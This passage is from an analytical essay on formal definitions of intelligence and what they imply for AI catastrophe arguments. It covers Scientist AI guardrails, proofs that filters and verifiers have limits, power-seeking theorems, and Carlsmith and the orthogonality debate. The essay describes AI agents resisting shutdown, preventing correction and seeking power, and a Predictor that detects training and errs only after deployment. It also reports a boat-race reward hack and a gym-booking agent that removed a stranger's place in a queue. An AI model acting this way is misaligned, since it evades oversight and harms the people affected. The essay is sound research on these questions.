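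The team calls the chatbot figure illustrative and says that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the argument that *R* is tiny relies heavily on something like independence, and errors in a neural network often share a cause. Suppose one untrained Predictor in a million has a single blind spot for gradual manipulation. It would pass all 10,000 replies for the same reason, so *R* could not be smaller than one in a million, however many replies the harm required. If training then made the blind spot 10,000 times as common, the bound would be no better than one in a hundred. This could happen even if the Predictor wasn't planning to cause harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* concedes in an appendix that harmful errors can be much less rare if many Predictors with the same loss make the same kind of error.

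A simpler argument doesn't require *C* to be small. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the ideal posterior, so it becomes safe if the ideal posterior is safe behind the guardrail. More computing power would then make the Predictor safer, contrary to the usual worry that it makes AI more dangerous. But the guardrail checks one answer at a time, and small risks can add up. If each answer raised the odds of harm by 1% and the effects compounded, 100 answers would multiply the odds by 2.7. The team says developers have to check or assume that the whole series of answers is safe.

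Developers could test the claim about *R* by training many Predictors from different starting points and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim, but dangerous Predictors might be hard to find, so a search that found none would not prove it.

The argument doesn't cover harm from people who misuse an honest Predictor, from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or from agents that someone builds around the Predictor. It also leaves out harm from interactions between several Predictors and from training data that someone has rigged to cause harm. And because it measures danger by what the data support, a Predictor can miss a hazard and still count as safe if the data contain no hint of that hazard.

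### Counting predictors and counting goals

The power-seeking theorems also rely on counting possibilities, but the two counts seem to support opposite conclusions. Turner and colleagues find that most ways of rearranging rewards favour keeping options open, whereas Bengio's team argues that hardly any of the possible Predictors are dangerous.

Both arguments can be right because they count different things. Turner and colleagues assume a system that pursues some goal, and ask which goals would lead it to avoid being shut down. The 2026 argument is about arbitrary ways of assigning probabilities to questions, and how many of them would produce answers that work together to cause a particular harm. A huge table of probabilities filled in at random would almost never behave like an agent. If one did, the reasoning of Turner and colleagues suggests that power would probably be useful to it.

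We can't infer from either count whether training produces something that pursues goals. Thorstad objected that we can't predict what a particular agent will do from facts about shuffled rewards, and the same objection applies here. Networks that translate French are also extremely rare among random networks, yet training reliably produces them because each improvement in translation lowers the loss. The 2026 theorem does include a term for the effect of training, *C*, but the safety argument then depends less on how rare dangerous Predictors are before training than on the claim that training doesn't lead towards them.

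A sceptic could say that good prediction might itself require something like pursuing a goal. To answer a hard question, a system has to decide which facts to consider and which lines of reasoning to drop. This planning concerns the system's own thoughts, and it would be dangerous only if the same machinery came to serve aims in the outside world. The team replies that a hidden planner of this sort would either show up in the Explainer's statements or have to keep up a consistent pattern of errors, which the training penalises. They admit that the Explainer's statements can't reveal anything the system knows but can't put into words.

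Bengio and colleagues make a related argument about the ideal posterior. A theory of the world with a hidden agenda would take longer to describe, and ten extra bits would cut its initial weight by a factor of 1,024. This penalty helps if the agenda is an addition to an otherwise complete theory, but it helps less if the shortest theory that fits the data already contains an agent, as a theory of human writing surely does. The Predictor must then represent the agent without adopting its goals, which is the purpose of relabelling the data.

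### Can a predictor guard another AI?

Bengio and colleagues also propose using Scientist AI to check the actions of other people's AI agents. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm, under every plausible reading of the safety rules, and block the action if that chance was too high.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this kind of filtering has limits. Under standard assumptions from cryptography, for some language models, a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot distinguish certain harmful requests from innocent ones, roughly because recognising the harm takes more computation than the filter has. Filtering answers can fail too. In some cases where it is hard to judge whether an answer is harmful, no efficient filter can pick out the harmful answers, even with more computing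 power than the model. They conclude that an AI system's judgment can't be separated from its intelligence and placed in an outside filter.

Ball and colleagues apply this directly to Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards. Ball and colleagues ask why, in that case, anyone would use the untrusted AI at all. They add that people sometimes have to carry out an action to judge how harmful it is, which a system that never acts can't do.

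These results show that bad cases exist, but they don't show that such cases are common. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways, though they argue that vulnerabilities which once looked contrived have led to real attacks. A cautious guardrail could block everything it can't assess. In the cases from the proofs, it can't tell harmful requests from innocent ones, so it would have to block both, which would make the system safer but less useful. There may still be a reason to keep the untrusted AI. Judging a plan is often easier than finding one, though the result about answers shows that judging isn't always easier. When it is, an agent and a guardrail of similar ability might do more together than the guardrail could do alone.

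*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a simpler proof that no safeguard of this kind is perfect. For any program that labels every agent safe or unsafe, there is an agent that it gets wrong. The agent runs the program on itself and does the opposite, making a dangerous request if the label is "safe" and a harmless one if the label is "unsafe". As in the bank run, the outcome depends on the prediction. But wrongly labeling an agent unsafe is much less harmful than wrongly labeling one safe, because the agent does no damage and its operators lose only a useful tool. The proof still allows a cautious program whose only errors are labeling safe agents unsafe.

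### Agency in the surrounding software

People want AI to do things as well as answer questions, and a few lines of code can turn a predictor into part of an agent. Suppose one of the seven states behind the three doors holds a prize, and nobody knows which. When asked for the chance of finding the prize behind each door, an honest predictor gives the highest probability to door C. A program that opens the most likely door will then open door C.

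Although the predictor has no goals and the program has no understanding, together with control of the doors they have all three pillars of agency, and they avoid the off state just as a reward-maximiser would. Bengio and colleagues themselves warn that a user could create an agent this way by repeatedly asking Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answers and feeding back the results.

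Bengio's team responds by putting any agency in the surrounding software. This would be an advantage over an agent whose goals are hidden in billions of learned numbers, because people could read the goal and ask an honest Predictor whether a plan would make the system harder to switch off. But the design allows that software to include an ordinary AI agent that thinks up the plans. The advantage would then be smaller, because that agent may have hidden goals.

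Using a predictor for scientific research could gradually turn it into an agent. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the system propose experiments according to how much they would reduce uncertainty about which theory is correct, which resembles the aim of Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent. In their plan, people run the experiments and a guardrail screens out dangerous ones. But a laboratory in a hurry might connect the system directly to its robots, and the system would then act to gain information without a person carrying out each experiment. Bengio and colleagues foresee that such a system might tamper with its sources of information, and suggest having it treat its own computations as outside the world it reasons about.

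A developer could go further and train the whole system on how well it completes tasks. If that training updates the Predictor, the 2026 argument no longer applies, because the training rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. Competition could push developers to do this if the resulting systems did better work.

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, treat the Predictor as one of several safeguards, alongside limits on what the agent can access, independent monitoring and human approval. One of their examples shows why the Predictor would need the other safeguards. An Australian man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked an AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a place, and removed the person at the front of the queue. A Predictor might have predicted this, but a guardrail would have stopped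 it only if someone had counted a stranger's lost place as a harm. A booking system that checked who was cancelling would have stopped it without any prediction.

### Experiments so far

There is little experimental evidence yet on whether the design works. LawZero's *Research* lists one experiment, which tested existing language models rather than a trained Predictor. The researchers switched off part of a model's internal activity or added noise to it while the model processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters easily identified the sentence, often with perfect accuracy.

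Developers sometimes switch off parts of a network during training, so researchers discuss whether a model could use the disturbance as a sign that it is being trained. This would matter for Scientist AI because a Predictor that could recognise training might make its harmful errors only after deployment, when the training loss can't measure them.

In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, and said that such resources would be essential for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI at scale. Some of those components are still at an early stage. The 2026 paper lists what relabelling the data must achieve but gives no finished method. As of the 2025 proposal, the methods for generating theories had worked only on short theories in particular fields.

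The team wants to train the eventual Predictor from scratch so that it doesn't inherit human drives from a language model. Before that, they suggest retraining an existing language model on relabelled data to test whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately. Researchers could also check whether the retrained model distinguishes "this is true" from "someone said this" in subjects where its training data contains almost nothing but people's claims.

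## Are the three kinds of definition equivalent for an ideal agent?

Scientist AI is meant to separate prediction from the pursuit of goals. This would fail if prediction and goal pursuit became the same thing at a high enough level of intelligence. A perfect predictor would then also be a perfect reward-maximiser and would preserve its options, so the choice of definition would not affect the risk.

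Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) make the strongest claim of this kind in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*. They argue that an ideal reward-maximiser also maximises empowerment (how much information its actions could transmit to its later observations) and minimises free energy (the upper bound on surprise used in active inference). They conclude that such an agent would seek power for its own sake as well as to earn reward. They report no experiments, so their case depends entirely on the mathematics.

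### An agent that predicts itself

AIXI, the highest scorer on universal intelligence, chooses each action by searching through every possible future, including its own later choices. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines Self-AIXI, an agent that replaces most of this search with learning. Like AIXI, it keeps a weighted set of hypotheses about its environment. It also keeps a weighted set of hypotheses about its own policy, which it updates by observing its own actions. For each available action, it estimates the reward it would get by taking that action now and then behaving as the second set predicts, and it picks the action with the highest estimate.

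A chess player does something similar when they judge a move by how they usually play from the resulting position. By the agent's own estimate, each action it chooses is at least as good as what its self-model predicted it would do. The self-model then learns from that choice, so the agent bases later estimates on better choices.

Hayashi and Takahashi add a term to this rule. Their agent picks the action *a* with the highest value of

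*Q*(*a*) − *λ* log [*b*(*a*) / *s*(*a*)]

where *Q*(*a*) is the estimated reward, *b*(*a*) is the probability that the optimal policy gives to the action, and *s*(*a*) is the probability that the self-model gives to it. The number *λ* sets the strength of the term. The average of the logarithm over the optimal policy's choices measures the gap between the two policies. If the optimal policy always opens door A and the self-model gives each door a probability of 1/3, the gap is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The gap is zero when the policies agree.

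The abstract calls this "one of its established terms", but Catt and colleagues' agent has no such term. Hayashi and Takahashi acknowledge that their rule gives the original agent only when *λ* is zero.

The sign of *λ* is also a problem. The term is meant to penalise departures from the optimal policy, and *λ* is positive in the main text. But a positive *λ* lowers the score of door A in the example, because the optimal policy favours that door more than the self-model does. The appendix makes *λ* negative, which pushes the agent towards the optimal policy. With either sign, the agent has to know the optimal policy to calculate the term, and an agent that knew the optimal policy could follow it without the term.

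### From a policy gap to empowerment

Variational empowerment is an established way to estimate empowerment when the exact calculation is too hard. Imagine an observer who sees what happened and guesses which action caused it. The more the agent's actions control events, the better the observer can guess. Researchers train a program to make these guesses and subtract a penalty for its errors:

variational empowerment = information − guessing error

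The estimate is never higher than the true information, and it equals the true information when the program guesses as well as possible.

Hayashi and Takahashi then replace the ideal guesser with the optimal policy and the trained guesser with the self-model. The guessing error becomes the gap between the optimal policy and the self-model, so closing that gap raises variational empowerment. They conclude that as Self-AIXI learns to match AIXI, it comes to maximise empowerment.

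They assume this substitution without proving it, but a guesser infers an action from its outcome, while a policy sets the probabilities of the next action from the past. In room C, an observer who sees where the agent landed can be certain which move it made, even if the policy gave that move a probability of only 1/4. Taken literally, the substitution would make the information in any single action zero in every room, because a policy can't depend on an outcome that hasn't happened yet, so its "guess" would be the same whatever the observer saw.

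Empowerment also counts everything an agent could do, including things an optimal agent would never do. If one state in room C holds all the reward, the agent goes there and stays, so its actual moves carry no information, although its empowerment is still 2 bits. *Active Inference* (2026), which uses empowerment to study agency in AI systems, makes the same distinction, saying that once an agent starts optimising an objective, "the available action distributions shrink and empowerment with them".

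### The step to free energy

Hayashi and Takahashi define free energy as the gap between the true probabilities of actions and outcomes and those in the agent's model. This gap can't be negative, and it is zero whenever the model is right. They then replace it with an approximation, the surprise of the outcomes under the model minus variational empowerment.

Suppose the agent in room C tries all four states equally often and has a perfect model. Its surprise is zero and its variational empowerment, in the ordinary sense, is 2 bits, so the approximation gives −2 bits, but the correct answer is zero. In the off state, the approximation and the original free energy are both zero. The original free energy therefore doesn't favour room C over the off state, and the preference for options comes from the approximation.

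Rewards can be soundly derived from an active-inference agent's expectations by taking the logarithm of the probability it assigns to each state. The earlier agent expected to be off only one time in a thousand, with the six room states equally likely. In base 2, this gives rewards of −9.97 for the off state and −2.59 for each room state. A reward-maximiser with these rewards avoids the off door but is indifferent between rooms B and C. The active-inference agent instead prefers room C by 1 bit, because its score also includes a bonus for variety in what it observes, which is 1 bit in room B and 2 bits in room C.

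An expectation in active inference therefore works as a reward, but the agent also has an interest in variety. Kiefer quotes an earlier claim that empowerment is a special case of active inference "when we can ignore risk", meaning when every plan fits the agent's expectations equally well. An agent that strongly expects to be off can't ignore risk in this sense.

### What the limit shows

Even if we accept all these substitutions, a problem remains with Hayashi and Takahashi's last step, which is that the gap shrinks to zero as the agent learns, so variational empowerment reaches its maximum. This is only the maximum over possible guessers, with the agent's situation held fixed. It equals the information available where the agent is, which may be very little.

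Closing the gap doesn't move an agent to states of high empowerment, as the example of the three doors shows. If only the off state gives reward, the optimal agent goes through door A. It then has only one possible action, which the optimal policy and the self-model both predict with certainty, so the gap and the agent's empowerment are both zero. An agent in room C whose gap was still 1 bit would have a variational empowerment of 1 bit, which is more than the fully trained agent has.

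Hayashi and Takahashi give an example in which two regions offer the same short-term reward, but one gives the agent more control. They say that a purely reward-driven agent might be indifferent between the regions, while an empowerment-seeking agent would choose the one with more control. AIXI also considers later rewards, so it prefers the region with more control if it expects more reward there later, which is ordinary instrumental power-seeking. If the extra control would never bring more reward, AIXI is indifferent between the regions, so it doesn't maximise empowerment.

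A designer could make Hayashi and Takahashi's conclusion true by adding empowerment to an agent's reward, but they themselves say that designers can reduce such a bonus over time so that the original reward eventually dominates.

Even the claim that the gap closes needs more support. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI eventually receives as much reward as AIXI, but agents with different policies can receive equal reward. If every state in room C gives the same reward, an agent that stands still receives as much as one that circles the room.

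The proof also assumes that the agent sensibly judges actions it wouldn't normally take. Suppose the agent returns to the doors after each visit, and its self-model wrongly predicts that if it entered room C, it would stand in a worthless corner. It may then keep choosing a smaller reward in room B and never discover its mistake. Catt and colleagues conjectured that such failures occur only in exotic cases. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* disproves this by constructing a failure with the standard simplicity weighting, though on a specially chosen reference machine. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) repair the result by making the agent act at random a small fraction of the time, which brings its long-run reward within a small margin of the best possible.

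### From earning reward to predicting

Some links between the definitions hold, but only in one direction. An agent that earns reward in unfamiliar environments has to predict something. AIXI, for example, contains Solomonoff's ideal predictor and couldn't compare plans without it.

An agent may need to predict only a narrow set of things. Kim and Lee designed another ideal agent, AIQI, which predicts only how much total reward will follow each action. It can learn that door A is worth 1 without any explicit idea of what is behind the door. They prove that AIQI also comes as close as desired to the best possible reward in the long run, provided its hypotheses include the correct one about its future rewards.

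An agent that can pursue many different goals needs to know more. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that such an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a world model, which is an approximation of the environment's rules that gives the probability of each next state after each action.

The proof works by giving the agent carefully chosen goals. Suppose we want to know how often a worn switch works. We tell the agent that it can succeed either by pulling the left lever and then having the switch work at most 30 times in 100 tries, or by pulling the right lever and then having it work more than 30 times. A competent agent pulls the lever for the more likely result. We repeat this with other numbers in place of 30, and we can estimate how often the switch works from the number at which the agent changes levers.

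The error in the reconstructed probability is at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

where *P* is the true probability, *n* is the number of subgoals the agent can handle in sequence, and *δ* is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. If *P* is 30%, *n* is 101 and *δ* is 10%, the estimate is within about 7 percentage points. Agents that can handle longer goals must contain more accurate models. An agent that only pursues goals one step ahead need not contain one at all.

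Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler version of the method in random environments with 20 states. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully see.

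The theorem requires that every state be reachable from every other, which excludes the three-door example because the agent can't leave the off state. The theorem therefore can't show that a capable agent must understand permanent shutdown, one of the things Omohundro's chess robot needs to understand before it can resist being turned off.

### Why a world model need not contain an agent

The theorem shows that every sufficiently general agent contains a world model, but it doesn't imply that every good world model contains an agent. Richens and colleagues compare their method, which uses a policy and its goals to find a world model, with planning, which uses a world model and a goal to find a policy. A world model alone doesn't determine a goal or a policy. For example, a perfect model of the three doors is the same whether someone rewards the off state or a state in room C, but the best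 plan is different.

Still, a world model provides much of what an agent needs. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate one can be used to find good plans for any well-defined objective without further experience of the world. Surrounding software could supply the rest, as with Scientist AI.

Knowledge can also increase an agent's control. *Active Inference* proposes that exploring raises empowerment as the agent calculates it. Suppose an agent in room C has four unlabelled buttons that each lead to a different state. Until it learns which is which, its predictions are the same for every button, so it calculates its empowerment as zero. Afterwards it calculates 2 bits. This partly supports Hayashi and Takahashi's suggestion that curiosity leads to power, but an agent can use its new control for anything, including switching itself off if one of the buttons does that.

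### When keeping options open earns reward

Options and reward are most closely connected when an agent doesn't yet know its goal. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study an assistant whose true goal a person will reveal later. They compare it to an Uber driver without a passenger, who does well to wait somewhere convenient for many possible trips. On a suitable scale, the value of the assistant's plan is the average of

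reward before the goal is known + *γ*^(*t*+1) × POWER(*s*)

where *t* is the step at which the assistant learns its goal, *s* is the state it is in at that step, and *γ* is the discount. POWER is the average best reward it could then get over all the goals it might have.

If every state has the same expected reward, the first part is the same for every plan, so the best plan maximises the second part. The best plan also maximises the second part if the agent doesn't discount the future, because the reward it gets while waiting becomes negligible compared with the reward from the endless future that follows. The table applies this to the three doors, with independent and evenly spread rewards and no discounting.

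| When the agent learns its goal | Best choice of door |
|---|---|
| Before choosing a door | The door to the most rewarding state |
| Just after going through a door | C for every agent |
| Never | All three are equally good |

While the goal is unknown, keeping options open is therefore a good substitute for pursuing reward, as long as the agent will learn the goal in time to use the options. If the agent could wait outside the doors, it would do so only until it learned its goal, whereas an agent that maximised empowerment would keep waiting. Which options are worth keeping still depends on which goals are likely.

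*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proves a limited result in the opposite direction, from options to reward. It describes an assistant that increases the information a person's actual actions carry about future states. Over a long enough horizon, this guarantees the person at least a certain average reward. The proof assumes that the person pursues their goals fairly sensibly, can reach every state, and is equally likely to have any of a wide range of goals. The guarantee covers only the average over those goals, so the assistant could still fail to help a particular person.

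The 2022 model assumes that the agent can't influence whether or when it learns its true goal, and this is the model's biggest simplification for an AI that keeps its own options open. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli warn that an agent that shares a world with people might stop them from correcting it so that it could keep pursuing its present objective. It would then keep its options open without ever using them for the goal people wanted to give it.

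## Which arguments for AI catastrophe rest on a definition of intelligence?

The three kinds of definition don't coincide even for an ideal agent, so an argument about AI catastrophe that works with one of them may fail with another. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), the most detailed version of the argument, avoids much of this problem by hardly using the word "intelligence". Carlsmith calls a system more intelligent than humans if it is better than they are at things like planning, learning, communicating and remembering. He says he doesn't mean "achieving objectives", a meaning close to Legg and Hutter's definition, and that very little will depend on the term.

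### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith uses three properties in place of intelligence. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It does agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if that model can predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if the system had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off.

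The Go program AlphaGo plans, but it models only the board, so it lacks strategic awareness. If a language model writes a business plan because that is the likely continuation of a text, it isn't doing agentic planning, since it didn't choose the words to promote an objective.

Carlsmith's argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070. He gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

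| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties. | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% |
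| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises gives about 5%. He published these figures in April 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. When he tried low and high estimates for each premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, so the structure of the argument is more useful than the overall estimate. The figures for the first two premises are also outdated, since developers now build and sell agents that carry out long plans.

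The first premise introduces capability and agency, and the later premises rely on both. It also introduces power, because it counts a system as having advanced capability only if the system is good at something that brings power. But a system could meet this definition through engineering skill alone, without wanting the power that skill brings. Systems that seek power appear only from the third premise onwards.

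The third premise is about training, and no definition of intelligence can establish it. Carlsmith supports it mainly by arguing that developers have to shape an AI's objectives indirectly. Developers rewarded one system for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race, and it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Even with a perfect reward, a system trained on mazes that all have a green arrow at the exit may learn to look for green arrows instead of exits.

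The sixth premise, that losing power to AI systems would be an existential catastrophe, is not quite true by definition. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilisation could realistically reach, and losing power to AI systems would not do that if the systems used the power well. He doubts that all very intelligent systems would discover the right objectives and adopt them. An AI programmed to lose at chess doesn't start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent. The argument therefore uses something like the orthogonality thesis, but only to support one of its six premises.

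### Power is useful "almost by definition"

Carlsmith still needs a reason to expect a capable planner with flawed objectives to seek power. He says power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition". This follows because he takes power to mean whatever tends to be useful to many kinds of agents with many different objectives. He refers readers to Turner and colleagues for a formal version.

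It is only "almost" by definition because something can help with most objectives and still be useless for a particular agent's objective. In the three-door example, room C serves more goals than the off state does, but it doesn't help an agent that wants to be off.

An agent may not pursue power even when power would help it. Carlsmith calls instrumental convergence "an empirical claim" and describes a case where it would fail. In it, an AI that runs an electricity grid is meant to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only one. The AI plans well and could plan better by breaking into other computers, but it never considers plans that involve gaining power. Training might produce such a habit, since developers will presumably penalise any power-seeking they can see. Carlsmith finds this a "delicate dance", because the system would have to know that power would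 help and consistently ignore that fact.

He cites an OpenAI hide-and-seek experiment as evidence that systems do discover the value of resources. Two teams of AI agents learned to seize and lock movable blocks and ramps, although OpenAI rewarded them only for hiding or finding. He notes that it isn't clear how much the agents planned, and that nobody was trying to discourage the behaviour. The experiment is therefore better evidence that power is useful than that training can't remove power-seeking.

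People also seek power selectively, depending on how much it would help them and how hard it is to get. Most don't devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but Carlsmith expects that most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

Carlsmith admits that he has tried to build part of the conclusion into his terms. He wants his definitions of agentic planning and strategic awareness to be strong enough that we should expect a system to seek power if it is planning in pursuit of flawed objectives, gaining power would promote them, and the system's model allows it to recognise this. But definitions that strong make the first premise harder to establish. The grid controller, for example, can carry out long and successful plans without taking every useful opportunity to gain power, so success at long tasks wouldn't show that a system is a planner in the strong sense.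 Carlsmith warns that people may use a weaker concept at one point in the argument and a stronger one at another.

His argument therefore rests partly on definitions of planning and awareness. Replacing his loose account of intelligence with any of the three formal ones would not change any of the six premises, nor would it close the gap that Thorstad sees between power being useful and agents pursuing it far enough to disempower humanity.

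Carlsmith returned to this gap in a later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, where he argues that classic analyses rely heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over the world very easily and by many routes. If takeover is difficult, an AI's choice about whether to attempt it looks more like deciding whether to start a company than deciding whether to cross the street for a cheque. Tarsney likewise finds that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. How easy a takeover would be depends on the world's defences as well as the AI, so it cannot be determined from a measure of the AI's intelligence alone.

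### Two meanings of "intelligence"

A shorter and more familiar version of the argument depends much more on the word. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct it from two premises:

1. People could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

The argument's conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise, they take it to mean general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities, which a superintelligence would have to a greater degree. In the second, they take it to mean instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. If they are right, the conclusion doesn't follow,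 because the two premises are about different kinds of intelligence.

They then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, and someone raised to care only about counting grains of sand could come to see that as a waste of a life. A machine that far exceeds people in every mental ability should be able to do the same.

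If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. Programs already play Go far better than any person, and they threaten nobody because their calculations cover only the board. Omohundro's chess robot becomes dangerous only when its planning extends to its electricity supply and the people who control it. Müller and Cannon treat this ability to look beyond a task as a mark of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

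Müller and Cannon imagine a greatly improved Go program. Supporters of the standard argument expect it to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet they don't expect it to realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why its realisations should stop there, and call the limit arbitrary.

### Häggström's reply

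The mathematician Olle Häggström answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he distinguishes between considering whether something is true and concluding that it is, either of which "realise" might mean. A superintelligent Go program could certainly consider whether killing everyone is bad, since people can, but it might not conclude that it is. More intelligence doesn't make every conclusion easier to reach. For example, a more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that conclusion is false.

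A clever program whose goal is to win at Go can correctly classify killing everyone as bad, in the sense of reducing the balance of pleasure over suffering, without this affecting its choices. If "bad" instead means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone isn't bad, and the program will classify it that way.

An AI could also reflect on its goal without giving it up. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible evaluates whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips that would result. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal.

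Häggström describes an exception to the claim that a machine would preserve its goal. A more powerful AI could threaten to destroy a paperclip-maximizing machine and every paperclip the AI finds, but offer to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the machine adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. The machine would then rewrite its goal because doing so would result in more paperclips.

Häggström concedes that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligent machine can have a stable goal such as making paperclips. That assumption would be wrong if moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it. He adds that it might not save us even if it were true. If morality demanded as much pleasure as possible, for example,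 a moral superintelligence might replace people with something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

### Can one formal definition serve both premises?

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence includes the ability to step outside a task, which Müller and Cannon say is missing from instrumental intelligence. A program that understands only a Go board would get a very low score, as would Deep Blue. A high scorer must also do well in worlds where the board is a small part of what matters and the way to win is to bribe the opponent or protect the power supply. But the reward comes from outside the agent, and the formula does not measure whether the agent asks if that reward is worth having.

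This also answers the charge that the line is arbitrary. Any agent that plans in a wide world needs facts about which actions lead to which results, and "I can't win if I'm turned off" is one of them. The agent doesn't need to accept that "some things matter more than winning", because accepting it doesn't help the agent win. Such a planner may lack part of what people call intelligence, as Müller and Cannon could reply, but it can be dangerous without that part.

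However, the original formula doesn't quite express the orthogonality thesis, because agents score highly on it by pursuing whatever reward their environment provides. The three-door example has four versions that differ in what earns the reward. An agent that always heads for one particular state in room C succeeds when the reward is for that state or for being in either room, and fails in the other two versions. An agent that understands each version succeeds in all four. A machine that cares only about paperclips would score lower for the same reason, unless it collected other rewards in order to get paperclips.

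Wyeth and Hutter's generalised AIXI fits the orthogonality thesis better. A designer can give it a wide range of utility functions, so the thesis holds for it almost by construction.

The other two families of definitions can't support both premises. Wissner-Gross's definition makes the second premise false, because an agent whose final goal is to switch itself off can't count as highly intelligent. A prediction definition makes the second premise easy to accept, since the same world model can serve opposite goals, but it doesn't support the first, because accurate forecasts don't put a system beyond anyone's control.

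So the standard argument doesn't have to use "intelligence" in two senses, but it has a different weakness. Its second premise is only that a dangerous combination of intelligence and goals is possible. Häggström accepts this reading and points out that any probability above zero counts as a risk, but readers deciding whether to worry need to know how large the probability is. That depends on which goals training produces. Müller and Cannon's point about reflection may matter more to that question, because a system that learns from human writing might also learn the human habit of questioning its goals. Even then, it might not adopt better goals, since people sometimes revise theirs for the worse.

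Müller and Cannon say that highly capable instrumental AI could still cause very significant damage, which might amount to a catastrophe, if people designed or used it badly. Their objection is therefore partly about whether to call such a machine superintelligent.

### Does achieving goals just mean having power?

In a May 2026 essay, *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel questions the definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. When he gave someone this definition, they asked whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had basically defined intelligence as power, and that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

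Patel considers a narrower definition of intelligence, the ability to handle abstract ideas, but observes that the most powerful people don't have the most of this ability. He thinks power comes mainly from the authority and trust that get many people to work together. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, yet Britain built an empire partly because it had many people like him. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, and thinks this is a better picture of the future than a single AI that outthinks everyone.

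The Stalin example works against the informal phrase but not against Legg and Hutter's formula. Stalin achieved his goals in one environment, with a party and a state at his command. The formula places every agent in the same environments and compares their rewards. To score Stalin, we would need to know how well he would have done as a steam engineer, a shepherd or a player of an unfamiliar game. His office was part of his situation, so it would raise his empowerment but not his universal intelligence.

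Patel is more persuasive when he says that AI systems are becoming smarter through training on specific valuable tasks such as coding, and that this kind of ability isn't strongly correlated with power. A high score on universal intelligence would require skill in environments where an agent has to persuade people and outmanoeuvre rivals, and success at coding is only weak evidence of that skill. Someone who defines superintelligence as success in every domain, and cites progress in programming as evidence that it is coming, still has to explain why the other skills will follow.

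One reader, Lucas Klein, replied to Patel that power can depend strongly on intelligence even if the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent. He asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Other traits, such as charisma, desire for power and risk tolerance, also matter.

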